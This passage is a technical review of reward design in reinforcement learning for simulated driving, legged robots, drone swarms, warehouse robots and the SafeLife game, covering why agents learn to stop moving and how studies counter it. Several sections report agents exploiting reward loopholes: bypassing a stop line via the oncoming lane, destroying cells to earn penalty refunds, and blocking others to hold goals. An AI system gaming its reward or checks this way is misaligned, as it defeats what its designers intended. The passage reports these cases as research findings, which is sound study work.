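- *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. A car that crashes and never arrives scores below a parked one, so this reward passes. Its indifference point is lenient, at three successes to four crashes. Episodes also continue after a collision, so a car that hits another and then reaches its goal earns 0.25, more than it would by staying put.
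- Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give 0.25 points per waypoint and draw the weight of the collision penalty at random. At the highest weight, a collision at 10 metres per second costs 2 points. Counting only these two terms, a car that passes more than eight waypoints before crashing outscores a parked one.

Three examples can't show whether the field has improved, but the problem clearly outlived the audit.

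Other researchers have built tools from the idea of comparing rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how closely a reward's ranking of outcomes matches a person's. In a study with 11 participants, those who had the score found the work less demanding and more often chose rewards that led to better policies. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the inspection. Its software searches a combined formal model of the reward and the vehicle for cases where the reward breaks a stated rule, such as a rule that no reward may increase once the car is in an unsafe situation. The designer can then correct the reward before training begins.

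## A driving agent that stopped driving when training was scaled up

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars under two kinds of reward and varied how much data went into each update. With more data per update, cars trained under an established reward got stuck not driving on many routes, while cars trained under a simpler one drove better.

The experiments used CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns with traffic, pedestrians and traffic lights. The test consisted of 36 routes between one and two kilometres long, each with 5 to 21 staged dangers, such as another car running a red light.

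The main measure was the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. A car that never sets off therefore scores 0. If the factor for running a red light is 0.7, a car that finishes the route but runs two red lights scores 100 × 0.7² = 49.

### The Roach reward

The established reward comes from Roach, a driving agent that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) introduced in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. It adds up separate terms:

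| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 per step at the desired speed, falling by 1 for every 6 metres per second of error |
| Position | −0.5 per step for each metre from the centre of the planned lane |
| Direction | −1 per step for each radian (57 degrees) away from the lane's direction |
| Steering | −0.1 for a step on which the steering changes noticeably |
| Collision, red light or stop sign | −1, and a further −1 for each metre per second of speed; ends the episode |
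| Leaving the route, or 90 seconds without moving | −1; ends the episode |

The desired speed is 6 metres per second on a clear road, and hand-written rules lower it to zero as the car nears an obstacle or a red light. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde had already used a desired-speed reward of this kind in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019).

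A car parked straight in the middle of a clear lane earns 0 per step, and a car that drives perfectly earns 1. But moving earns more than standing still only once the car can steer. At 1 metre per second, a car earns a sixth of a point per step for its speed, and drifting a third of a metre from the centre of the lane or pointing about 10 degrees off course is enough to cancel that.

The penalty for not moving is too far in the future to help. The car makes ten decisions per second, and training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a penalty 90 seconds away is reduced to 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about a ten-thousandth, of its size.

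When Zhang and colleagues trained their car with a standard version of PPO, it learned to stay still. They added an exploration term that applies to the last ten seconds of a failed episode and pushes the policy toward braking if the car collided or accelerating if it was blocked. The term changes the policy directly instead of adding to the return, so discounting doesn't weaken it. Changing the probability distribution from which the car draws its actions also helped substantially, but some runs still collapsed without the exploration term.

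Some driving rewards do make standing still the best policy. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its method with agents trained with PPO on penalties alone, and those agents learned to stay almost still. Without a reward for moving forward, a stationary car can't increase its return by setting off.

### Larger batches, opposite results

PPO collects experience in batches and averages each update over part of a batch, called a mini-batch. Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch from 256 to 1,024 driving steps by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates.

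| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL's simpler reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Each entry is the average of five training runs, each evaluated three times, and the spread is the standard deviation across runs. The drop from 34 to 2 is far too large to be chance, but it is much less certain that the gap between the two best entries, 34 and 38, is real.

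With the Roach reward and the larger mini-batch, the cars earned good position and direction rewards by not driving, but missed the speed reward. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. The reward function was the same as in the runs that scored 34, and it gives a higher reward for competent driving than for staying parked, so these cars were in a local optimum.

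Jaeger and colleagues hypothesise that larger mini-batches smooth the optimisation. Each update is estimated from a sample of experience, so it contains random error, and averaging over four times as many independent steps would halve that error. Random error can push a policy out of a shallow local optimum by chance. With less of it, updates follow the local gradient more closely, which for a car that can't yet steer leads toward standing still.

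The study doesn't measure this error, and two features of the experiment leave room for other explanations:

- Training used about 10 million steps of driving at either size, so the larger mini-batch meant a quarter as many updates, roughly 39,000 instead of 156,000. Cars that had just begun to accelerate may simply have needed longer. The simpler reward did better with the same reduced number of updates, so this explanation works only if the Roach reward needs more of them.
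- The training settings came from work on Atari video games and didn't include Roach's exploration term. The experiment therefore tested the Roach reward without the part of Roach that was designed to get stationary cars moving.

The learning rate matters as well as smoothness. When Jaeger and colleagues kept Roach's original settings but used a learning rate 25 times higher, which makes the updates larger, the score fell from 22 to 2.

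In a later study, *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) showed that learning in PPO can stall because updates are too large for the noisy data they are based on, so the policy keeps moving around an optimum without settling. Collecting a larger batch of data for each update fixed this, and in one demanding environment their agent kept improving for a trillion steps.

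The results with CaRL's simpler reward fit that account, since the larger mini-batch raised the average score and cut the spread between runs from 11 to 3. The two findings are compatible if precise updates help when the local gradient leads toward driving and hurt when it leads toward parking. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the mini-batch at its old size and making more updates from each larger batch. Testing this with the Roach reward would show whether the agent parked only because it received too few updates.

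### Progress as the only source of reward

The simpler reward for a time step is

r_t = RC_t × ∏p_t − T.

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. ∏p_t is the product of several penalty factors, each between 0 and 1. T is a penalty that applies only when an episode ends. A whole route is worth at most 100 points, and a car that stays still earns nothing.

Minor faults multiply the reward for progress instead of subtracting from it:

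| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Straying from the centre of the lane | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 as the excess reaches 8 km/h |
| Being on course to hit something within a second | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable driving | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car breaks up to six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning |

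Suppose a step of clumsy progress is worth 0.05 points and the car commits a fault during it. If the fault subtracts 0.1, the step is worth −0.05, and the car would have done better to stay still. If the fault halves the reward instead, the step is still worth 0.025. A penalty that multiplies the reward in this way can't make a step of progress worth less than standing still, however badly the car drives.

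It can make the two equal, so factors that a beginner can't avoid triggering have to stay above zero. In CARLA, a comfort violation reduces the reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. If that factor were 0, a beginner that set off with a jerk would earn nothing during that time, however far it drove, and would have no reason to prefer driving to parking. With the published values, a car that breaks all six comfort limits and is also about to hit something keeps a quarter of its reward (0.5 × 0.5). The factors that reach zero apply for only one step at a time, so the car starts earning again as soon as it returns to its lane or slows down.

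The episode ends when the agent commits a major fault: colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or going 90 seconds without moving. T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for the other faults.

The training routes were one kilometre long, so 10 metres of faultless driving earns 1 point. A beginner that crashes after 10 metres therefore scores the same as a parked car, and one that gets any further scores higher. If T were 50, the beginner would have to cover half the route before crashing to match the parked car. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that the reward doesn't penalise a car for starting to drive.

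When a competent agent crashes, most of the penalty is the loss of future reward. At the finished agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h, continuing to drive is worth about 4.6 points after discounting, so the agent loses those 4.6 points plus T in a collision. Early in training, an agent that would soon have crashed anyway loses little more than T. So the effective penalty grows as the agent improves, much as it does under a reward curriculum, but without a schedule to tune.

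Deliberate collision can't pay either, because the worst that a car can expect from driving on is the same 1-point penalty later.

The reward fails the crash test from the audit, because a car that drives faultlessly for half a kilometre and then collides scores 49, while a parked car scores 0. CARLA's driving score also ranks a partly completed route above staying parked.

### Waiting at green lights

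The Roach reward also led some cars to stand still for a different reason. After about 2 million steps of training, they waited at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car standing there receives the full point per step with no risk of a collision. Red lights in CARLA often last a long time and green ones are short, so a car that stays put when the light turns green soon receives the full point again.

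Suppose the light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30. With Roach's discount factor, a car that waits forever earns about 59 points on average from the moment the light turns green, compared with 100 for a car that drives on perfectly. Waiting is better only for a car that would crash, on average, within about 16 seconds of driving at full speed.

The collision penalty contributes little to this. Removing it would lower the threshold only to about 15 seconds, because the main loss from a crash is the car's future reward. Without the points for standing at red lights, the car would earn nothing by waiting.

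This explains why the habit disappeared in many runs as the cars' driving improved. Even the trained cars slowed down as they approached green lights, and Jaeger and colleagues presume that this was to reach the light when it was next red. The simpler reward removes this incentive because it rewards only progress, and the discount factor gives the car a reason to make that progress sooner.

### Scaling to 300 million steps

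Larger mini-batches let many simulators collect data at once. Jaeger and colleagues trained their final agent on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on one computer with eight graphics processors. Its driving score was 64 ± 2 over three runs, compared with 31 ± 7 for the same design trained on 10 million steps with a mini-batch of 1,024.

On the same routes, Roach with its original settings scored 22, and Think2Drive, an agent that learns inside its own model of the simulator, scored 7. PlanT, which imitates a rule-based driver, scored 62. These comparisons mix the effect of the reward with that of the amount of training data, since Roach trained on a thirtieth as many steps. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that is told in advance about each staged danger, had the best score, 73.

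All of these agents also receive exact information about the road and the vehicles around them, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors. Jaeger and colleagues trained and tested in the same towns, covered seven types of danger, and did not try the policy on a real vehicle. The finished agent often missed motorway exits, and cars running red lights often hit it from behind.

They also used nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic, and a summed reward worked well there. The reward combined progress, distance from danger, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. A car standing still can collect the last three, or 11/16 of the total weight. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, training with this reward led to the local optimum of not driving. In nuPlan, the car begins each episode at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so it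 is already driving before it has learned anything. If it stops, recorded traffic that doesn't react to it may run into it.

With this reward and twice as much training, the agent's score in traffic that reacts to the car rose from 90.6 to 93.1 out of 100. The results don't separate the effects of the two changes, but they show that an agent can still learn to drive from a summed reward with large batches if the starting conditions keep the car moving.

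### Later work on the design

Some later driving studies use parts of the design but put subtracted penalties back. *CRAFT* (2026) takes its progress, route and safety terms from CaRL, then adds costs for steps in the wrong lane or off the route and a penalty for the first collision. It fine-tunes existing driving policies, so there is less risk than when training from scratch that penalties will stop the agent from setting off.

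*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which trains on recorded data, also multiplies progress by penalty factors. Five of the six factors have a minimum of 0.1 and the sixth a minimum of 0.5, so that poor driving never reverses the reward for progress. If all six were at their minimum, though, the product would be only 0.000005. Separate penalties for near-collisions and for nearly leaving the road can still make the reward for a step negative.

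Other designers still add all the reward terms together. In *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), the car loses 500 points for a collision and some points for driving slowly, and the episode ends if it stays slow for too long. A car that stops can therefore end the episode with a much smaller penalty than one that crashes. *CORAL* (2026) also sums its terms, but changes their weights over five stages of training.

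The strongest evidence that summed rewards can scale comes from self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in the Gigaflow simulator. The policy learned to drive robustly with a reward that summed terms whose weights varied at random between vehicles. Jaeger and colleagues point out that Gigaflow needed a trillion training steps to reach about the same nuPlan score as their agent did with a billion, although its faster simulator meant that the two used similar computing resources.

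The random weights may also help such a policy avoid parking. Sisask et al. followed Gigaflow's approach, and in their setup the reward for a single waypoint exceeds the penalty for a crash at 5 metres per second if the vehicle's collision weight is 0.1. At the maximum weight of 1, the penalty for the same crash equals the reward for six waypoints. Driving is therefore favoured from the start for vehicles with low weights, and those with high weights share the same network. Neither study tests this explanation.

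Sisask et al. achieved CARLA driving scores of only 17 to 30, while Gigaflow scored above 90. Their cars became blocked in 17% of scenarios, sometimes because they had braked in front of an oncoming vehicle and neither gave way. The traffic-light penalty also had a loophole for moving cars. It applied only to crossing the stop line in the car's own lane, and in about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

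*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple reward with a complex one, using 100 billion steps of self-play for each. The simple reward covered reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the complex one added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. With both rewards, the trained policy had a low collision rate among copies of itself but coped poorly with unfamiliar drivers, colliding much more often in traffic that followed a standard rule-based model. The gap was larger with the complex reward.

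Distelzweig and colleagues also question how much CaRL's nuPlan result means. A rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks 15 candidate speeds for collisions clearly beats CaRL on the same scenarios, which suggests that the test requires little negotiation with other drivers.

The variety of training situations matters too. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies by self-play on different numbers of maps. Without human data, raising the number of maps from 10 to 1,000 cut the rate of at-fault collisions in rule-based traffic from 42.8% to 5.8%. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Jaeger and colleagues had too few ready-made training situations in CARLA, so they wrote a program that generated random routes and placed hazards along them.

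## Robots trained among dense obstacles and other agents

Random scene generators like the one Jaeger and colleagues wrote give an agent variety but leave the difficulty of each scene to chance. Extra obstacles raise the penalty density, so a designer can leave the reward unchanged and still make the task more worth attempting by choosing which scenes the agent meets, where it starts and how many other agents are present.

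In some scenes no action reaches the goal without a collision, and what the agent learns there depends on whether the obstacles move. If a moving obstacle will hit the agent whatever it does, every action leads to much the same return, and the scene only adds noise to the updates. If fixed obstacles block the only route, moving incurs penalties that the agent can avoid by standing still. An agent that can't see far enough to tell a blocked route from an open one will apply what it learns on blocked routes to open ones too. The novice on the three-hazard route in the first section earns 4.6 points by trying, but if a crash were certain on just under a third of its routes, trying would earn it no more than standing still.

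### Selecting scenes by collision risk

Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, measured how often random generation produces scenes that an agent can learn from. Their agent is a simple simulated vehicle that controls its thrust and turning force and must avoid obstacles moving in straight lines. They rate each scene by simulating 121 paths, one for each combination of 11 constant thrusts and 11 constant turning forces. The scene's collision risk is the share of those paths that hit an obstacle within a set time.

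In a sample of 64,000 random scenes, about 36% had a risk of 0 and 24% had a risk of 1, so by this measure the agent's choice of action mattered in only the remaining 40%. The measure probably overstates the share of scenes in which a collision is unavoidable, because a vehicle that changes its controls along the way can sometimes escape when no constant setting would work. Hart and Okhrin acknowledge this weakness and plan to develop a better measure.

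Their baseline agent trained on random scenes of this kind, in which five obstacles crossed a 35-metre square during 500-step episodes. It avoided collisions in 70% to 75% of 2,000 test scenes, which contained one to three obstacles and covered all levels of risk equally.

The other agents trained on short episodes from a pool of five million scenes. Hart and Okhrin placed every obstacle in the pool so that it would hit the vehicle on at least one possible path, but not so soon that the agent had no time to react. They could then draw scenes to match any distribution of risk. They trained 21 agents, one for each combination of seven risk distributions and three mixes of one, two and three obstacles. Success rose with the share of high-risk scenes and with the number of obstacles, and the method clearly outperformed the baseline. Both trends also appeared with a simulated wheeled robot and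 a 320-metre tanker.

Training only on dangerous scenes worked less well than training on the full range of risk with an emphasis on high risk. In a further test, each agent trained on one of five bands of risk, with ten agents per band. Those trained on risks up to 0.2 did clearly worst. The other four bands gave similar results, but none matched the full range with the emphasis on high risk. Hart and Okhrin suspect that scenes with risks above 0.8 are too complex for an agent to learn from if it sees no others.

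Scene selection accounts for only part of the gap between the baseline and the other agents. The baseline also had longer episodes and a different reward, and the test scenes looked more like the selected training scenes than like the baseline's own. The comparison among the 21 agents has fewer confounding differences, since they shared a reward and an episode format.

The vehicle also has no destination. It earns its point by avoiding a collision until the obstacles are moving away, so braking to let them pass counts as success. For an agent with a destination, riskier scenes could make standing still the better choice, so it seems safer to add them once the agent can already reach its goals.

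### Restarting two seconds before a collision

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Nav*, use this order. They trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot to cross simulated rooms, 10 metres square and full of obstacles. In ordinary training, a collision ends the episode and the robot goes back to a normal starting position. It then has to find its way to the difficult spot again before it can practise there, so near-collisions make up very little of its experience. SEA-Nav changes this as follows:

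1. The simulator keeps a record of the robot's position, joint angles and speeds over the last 100 control steps, or two seconds.
2. When the robot hits something, the episode ends with a probability that starts at 0.1. Otherwise the robot incurs a collision penalty and carries on.
3. If the episode ends, the robot incurs a further penalty, so that it can't gain from colliding repeatedly.
4. With a probability of 0.8, the robot then restarts from its state about two seconds before the collision, moving at its original speed. Otherwise it restarts normally.
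5. As the robot gets better at reaching goals, collisions end the episode more often.

For the last step, a counter L goes up by 1 when the robot finishes within half a metre of the goal and down by 1 when it finishes more than two metres away. The probability that a collision ends the episode is

0.1 + 0.4 × min(L/1.5, 1).

The probability is 0.37 when the counter is at 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 1.5. The counter can go up to 10, so after a long run of successes it takes nine failures to lower the probability again.

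At the start, the robot therefore restarts from moments before the crash after at most 8% of its collisions, and later after up to 40%. These restarts make penalties denser, because a robot that starts two seconds from a wall at full speed is likely to hit it. The schedule delays most of them until the robot often reaches its goal. In the early phase, a robot that collides can usually continue and still earn the reward for reaching the goal, as Hao's robot arm could when it passed through the pillars.

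SEA-Nav also ends an episode only after the robot has stayed near the goal for a while, which gives the robot more experience of success. Its reward penalizes stalling.

The method has two other main parts. A shield corrects velocity commands that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle too quickly, and the robot trains with the shield switched on. A regularisation term discourages commands that change abruptly or exceed what the real machine can do. Chen and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested the results in their hardest rooms:

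| Version | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Without restarts and their curriculum | 83.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Without the shield | 74.3% | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| Without regularisation | 57.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% |

Removing the restarts made no difference in easy rooms, where both versions always succeeded, but it lowered success from 97% to 93% in medium rooms and increased both collisions and time-outs in hard ones. The restarts therefore seem to have made the robot more skilful. If they had only made it more timid, removing them would have reduced the time-outs.

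The test removed the restarts and the curriculum together, so it doesn't show whether the robot needed the curriculum. The published spreads measure variation across repeated tests rather than repeated training runs, so some of the seven-point gap could be luck. Chen and colleagues argue that longer training without restarts would mostly add experience of open floor. That is plausible, but they gave every version the same amount of training, so they didn't test it.

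On four real courses, with passages as narrow as 0.6 metres, the robot reached its goal in at least nine trials out of ten. It still tends to get stuck in dead ends and complex mazes.

### Adding other agents gradually

When the obstacles are other agents, a designer can start training with a few and add more. Ourari, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones that start on a circle and have to fly to the opposite side, so their direct paths all cross in the middle. The researchers began with four drones and gradually increased the number to 40.

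A drone's reward at each step is 0.3 times its speed toward the goal times its remaining distance, minus 1 for every other drone within seven metres. A drone 20 metres from its goal and approaching at 1 metre per second earns 6 points before penalties, enough to offset six neighbours. Drones therefore have little reason to hang back for most of the flight, and they might have learned to cross without the gradual increase.

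Each drone incurs the penalty, whichever drone caused the encounter. Ourari and colleagues found that this taught the drones to avoid each other even well outside the seven-metre radius. With five drones flying, their closest approach averaged 12.4 metres. With 50, it averaged 1.67 metres, just above the 1.5 metres that counted as a collision. Penalties that the drones couldn't always prevent led them to take wide detours, but they still crossed the circle.

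In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained eight drones to fly in formation. They then increased the number of drones in a single step, training copies of the policy in larger swarms for another 20% of the original training time.

| Drones in the swarm | Collisions per drone per minute, before and after extra training | Distance to target in metres, before and after extra training |
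|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.42, 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.57, 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.90, 0.16 | 0.86, 0.81 |
| 64 | 5.36, 0.29 | 1.70, 1.12 |
| 128 | 8.63, 1.37 | 4.32, 3.05 |

In swarms of 32 or more, the drones got closer to their crowded targets while colliding much less, so they did not reduce collisions by keeping away from the targets. The reward also discouraged keeping away, since a drone lost as many points for hovering one metre further from its target for five seconds as for a collision, 5 in each case.

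Neither drone study included a comparison swarm trained at full size from the start. The studies therefore show that policies first trained in small groups can learn to cope with large ones, but not that starting small was necessary.

*Curriculum-Based RL for Pedestrian Simulation* (Vizzari, Briola and Pisapia, 2024) compared training on a curriculum with training only on a hard scene. One simulated pedestrian progressed through 11 scenes, from nearly empty rooms to a doorway with people coming the other way. It moved to the next scene when its recent rewards passed a threshold, and finished by practising a selection of scenes together so that it wouldn't forget the early ones. The other pedestrian trained only at the doorway. Each took about an hour to train, not counting the first pedestrian's final practice.

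The reward heavily penalises clumsy walking. A pedestrian makes three decisions per second and loses 0.5 points for each one made within 0.6 metres of a wall, so four seconds next to a wall cancels the 6 points for reaching the final target. A pedestrian standing in the open within sight of a target loses about 0.02 points per minute, although it receives a large penalty if it runs out of time. In a test scene with sharp bends, the pedestrian trained without a curriculum often slowed down significantly.

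However, that pedestrian had never encountered a bend in training, so the result may reflect the variety of scenes more than their order. A fairer comparison would mix all 11 scenes from the start. Another result from Vizzari and colleagues suggests that variety helps. When they randomised the scenes more strongly in a version with larger training batches, training time fell from about 8,000 seconds to under 6,500, and the pedestrians slowed down less often.

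The Solo12 experiments, where walking robots followed commands poorly if the ground was rough from the start, isolated the effect of order better.

### Crowded grids from the first episode

In multi-agent path finding, many robots have to reach separate goals on a shared map without colliding, as in an automated warehouse. In *PRIMAL*, Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018) trained robots for this task on square grids, and crowded grids were common from the start. Each episode used a new grid with sides of 10, 40 or 70 cells, and the smallest size was twice as likely as either of the others. Obstacles covered 0% to 50% of the cells, most often around 33%.

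Sartoretti and colleagues found that sampling map sizes and densities evenly gave the robots too few encounters to learn coordination. When they stopped favoring small, dense maps, training converged to a worse policy.

Early exposure to clutter could have led these robots to stop moving, but several features of the training worked against that:

- In half of the episodes, the robots imitated a central planner that could see the whole map, so they had examples of success from the start.
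- Each robot started in a part of the map connected to its goal, so obstacles alone never made a goal unreachable.
- The training removed moves into walls from the robot's options instead of penalising them, which made learning more stable.
- Waiting away from the goal cost 0.5 points per step, while moving cost 0.3.

With the study's discount factor of 0.95, a robot that waits away from its goal forever loses 10 points, while one that wanders forever without colliding loses 6. This difference favors moving even before the robot has learned where to go. Without the difference, training converged poorly despite the demonstrations, possibly because the rewards and the demonstrations then pushed the policy toward different behavior.

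Robots received no penalty for standing on their goals, which led to another form of staying in place. In earlier training without measures to encourage cooperation, robots hurried to their own goals and never moved off them, even when they were blocking others. They would have received more reward by making way, because every robot receives 20 points when all of them are on their goals. Sartoretti and colleagues call this a selfish local maximum. They added a penalty of 2 points for staying on a goal while cutting another robot off or delaying it by more than ten steps.

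The finished policy handled up to 1,024 robots on a large empty map with a near-perfect success rate. In a small world packed with obstacles, it began to struggle with more than eight robots, while a central planner could handle up to 64. Even then, only a few robots failed to reach their goals. Since the planner could solve problems of this kind, those robots probably had a better option than waiting.

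*PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the remaining trouble at bottlenecks to indecision. A robot's policy may give similar probabilities to advancing, yielding and waiting, and it draws a new action at every step. The robot may then advance on one step and retreat on the next, blocking the robots behind it, even if the reward doesn't favour staying there. During training, a central planner therefore intervenes when a robot's action probabilities are too evenly spread.

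Robots can get stuck even when collisions are prevented. A common method replaces conflicting moves with safe ones just before the robots carry them out. If it sets priorities afresh at every step, it can block the same robot again and again. In PRIMAL3, He and colleagues give higher priority to robots that have waited longer. With this and other changes, the system coordinated up to 100,000 robots, and on random maps it succeeded about as often as leading search-based planners.

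### Learned refusal and the freezing robot problem

A robot can also stand still without any training or reward, because its planner classifies every available path as unsafe. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in their 2010 work on robots moving through dense crowds.

Ourari and colleagues observed something similar in two conventional methods for avoiding collisions. In a 100-second package-delivery test, groups of ten or more drones using a method called ORCA collected nothing. The other method treats nearby drones as sources of repulsive force, and these forces could cancel out and leave every drone in place. The learned policy collected an average of 5.8 packages in groups of ten. When two of its drones had overlapping goals, one gave way to the other. Trautman and Krause's solution likewise has the robot and the people around it cooperate to avoid each other.

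A frozen planner recalculates as the scene changes, so the robot moves again once the crowd clears. A robot that has learned not to move may stay put even in an empty room, because the behavior is part of its policy. A nearly empty scene is therefore a useful first test. Learned refusal to move calls for different training, such as easier scenes or starts closer to the goal. A planner that doesn't learn needs a better model of how others will react, or safety margins that adapt to the space. Chen and colleagues describe stalling in narrow passages as a case of the freezing robot problem, caused by a fixed safety setting, and their shield learns to adjust that setting.

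Learned policies can also freeze temporarily. Patel, Kumar and colleagues (2020) warn in *DWA-RL* that their robot might do so when obstacles suddenly come into view, because it needs several observations to judge how the obstacles are moving.

Waiting can also be the right decision. Suppose a robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a collision, and loses 0.1 for each step it waits. If crossing in front of a pedestrian carries a 20% chance of collision, setting off is worth 6 points on average. If the chance falls to 2% once the pedestrian has passed, setting off is then worth 9.6, so the robot should wait up to 36 steps for that to happen. Waiting doesn't help if the obstacle is a wall. The robot should then find a way around immediately, or not go at all if even a competent robot would probably crash.

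In a crowd of 17 pedestrians, Patel and colleagues' robot reached its goal without a collision in 40% of trials, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. They attribute the improvement to fewer collisions, but a success rate alone can't distinguish a robot that hit somebody from one that never set off, because both count as failures.

Reporting time-outs separately from collisions solves most of this problem, provided each trial has only one outcome. In the SEA-Nav comparison, the success, collision and time-out rates add up to about 100% for most methods. For two of the other methods, successes and time-outs alone add up to 100% in some rooms, so any trial with a collision must also have counted as a success or a time-out. This makes the collision rates of those two methods hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the comparison between versions of SEA-Nav.

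A time-out can also mean that the robot was slow or lost, so it would help to repeat the timed-out trials with a much longer limit than SEA-Nav's 30 seconds. A slow robot would eventually reach its goal, and a lost robot's recorded path would show that it had kept moving.

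## Safety penalties and safety budgets in test environments

Robots among obstacles can stop for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the size of a penalty contributes. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents with up to five penalty sizes in a simple game that tests whether an agent can do a task without wrecking its surroundings.

### Side effects in a grid game

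SafeLife takes place on a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each cell it creates on a marked blue square and 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes, and loses the same points if the change reverses. Leaving through the exit earns 1 more point.

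Fragile green patterns lie in the agent's way and don't affect its score. To protect them, Wainwright and Eckersley took λ points from the agent for each cell outside its goals that changed from its starting state, and gave them back if the cell changed back. They raised λ gradually to its full value, as in the reward curricula for walking robots. Some levels also contained spawners, which keep creating yellow cells at random.

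Each entry in the table gives the share of the task completed, followed by the damage to the green patterns, where 0 means no damage.

| λ | Create cells | Remove cells | Create cells, with spawners | Remove cells, with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48%, 0.35 | 76%, 0.27 | 48%, 0.27 | 76%, 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 48%, 0.33 | 70%, 0.21 | 39%, 0.22 | 70%, 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 42%, 0.21 | 70%, 0.19 | 29%, 0.23 | 29%, 0.10 |
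| 1.5 | 26%, 0.13 | 49%, 0.12 | 3%, 0.07 | 1%, 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 27%, 0.13 | 53%, 0.10 | – | – |

Without spawners, the largest penalty cut the damage by more than 60%, and the agents still did part of the task. With spawners, agents at λ = 1.5 did almost nothing. In the removal task, they left the green and yellow patterns almost untouched and stayed in the level until the 1,000-step limit.

The spawners make such a difference because the agent is also penalized for cells that it didn't change. New yellow cells appear as soon as a level begins, and each deducts λ points. Once the yellow cells have filled their area, the points deducted and returned roughly balance, so most of the penalty comes at the start. Training treats successive levels as one continuous run, so an agent that takes the exit faces the next burst of penalties sooner than one that waits for the time limit. Wainwright and Eckersley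 report that these early penalties discouraged agents from starting new episodes, and that their randomness obscured the reward for the task.

The removal agents at λ = 0.5 spent 988 steps in a level, compared with 131 for agents without a penalty, even though they completed 70% of the task on average and the exit opens at 50%. They also did ten times as much damage to the yellow patterns, because destroying new cells earned penalty refunds.

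In a navigation task, where the agent only has to reach the exit, a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 was enough to cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7%. At that weight, the penalty for ten new yellow cells cancels the point for reaching the exit, so the agents had lost their incentive to leave. They damaged the green patterns as much as before, which means they were neither standing still nor behaving more safely.

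Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes finer sweeps of λ in the same game. In the removal task with spawners, changing λ made little difference below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell close to zero only after performance had collapsed, so no setting gave a good compromise. In the creation task, every agent scored worse than a dummy that took no action, under a formula that combines task reward, speed and side effects.

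The discount factor γ matters in the creation task because a novice's patterns usually collapse soon after it builds them. If a cell worth 3 points dies ten steps later, the agent's discounted gain is 3(1 − γ¹⁰). That is 0.79 points with γ = 0.97 but only 0.03 with γ = 0.999, so an agent with the larger factor has almost no reason to start building. If γ is too small, the agent gets stuck beside its existing patterns, guarding them against immediate losses. Wainwright and Eckersley chose 0.97 and found that performance was sensitive to γ, especially early in training. In the navigation task, which involves no building, γ affected the score only weakly in the Weights & Biases sweep, much less than λ did.

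### A budget in place of a penalty

A designer may know how many accidents are acceptable without knowing how many points an accident should cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can calculate the right weight from a safety requirement before training. They recommend constrained reinforcement learning, which counts unsafe events as a separate cost and limits the expected total. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost, the problem is to

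maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. The usual method combines the two parts in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

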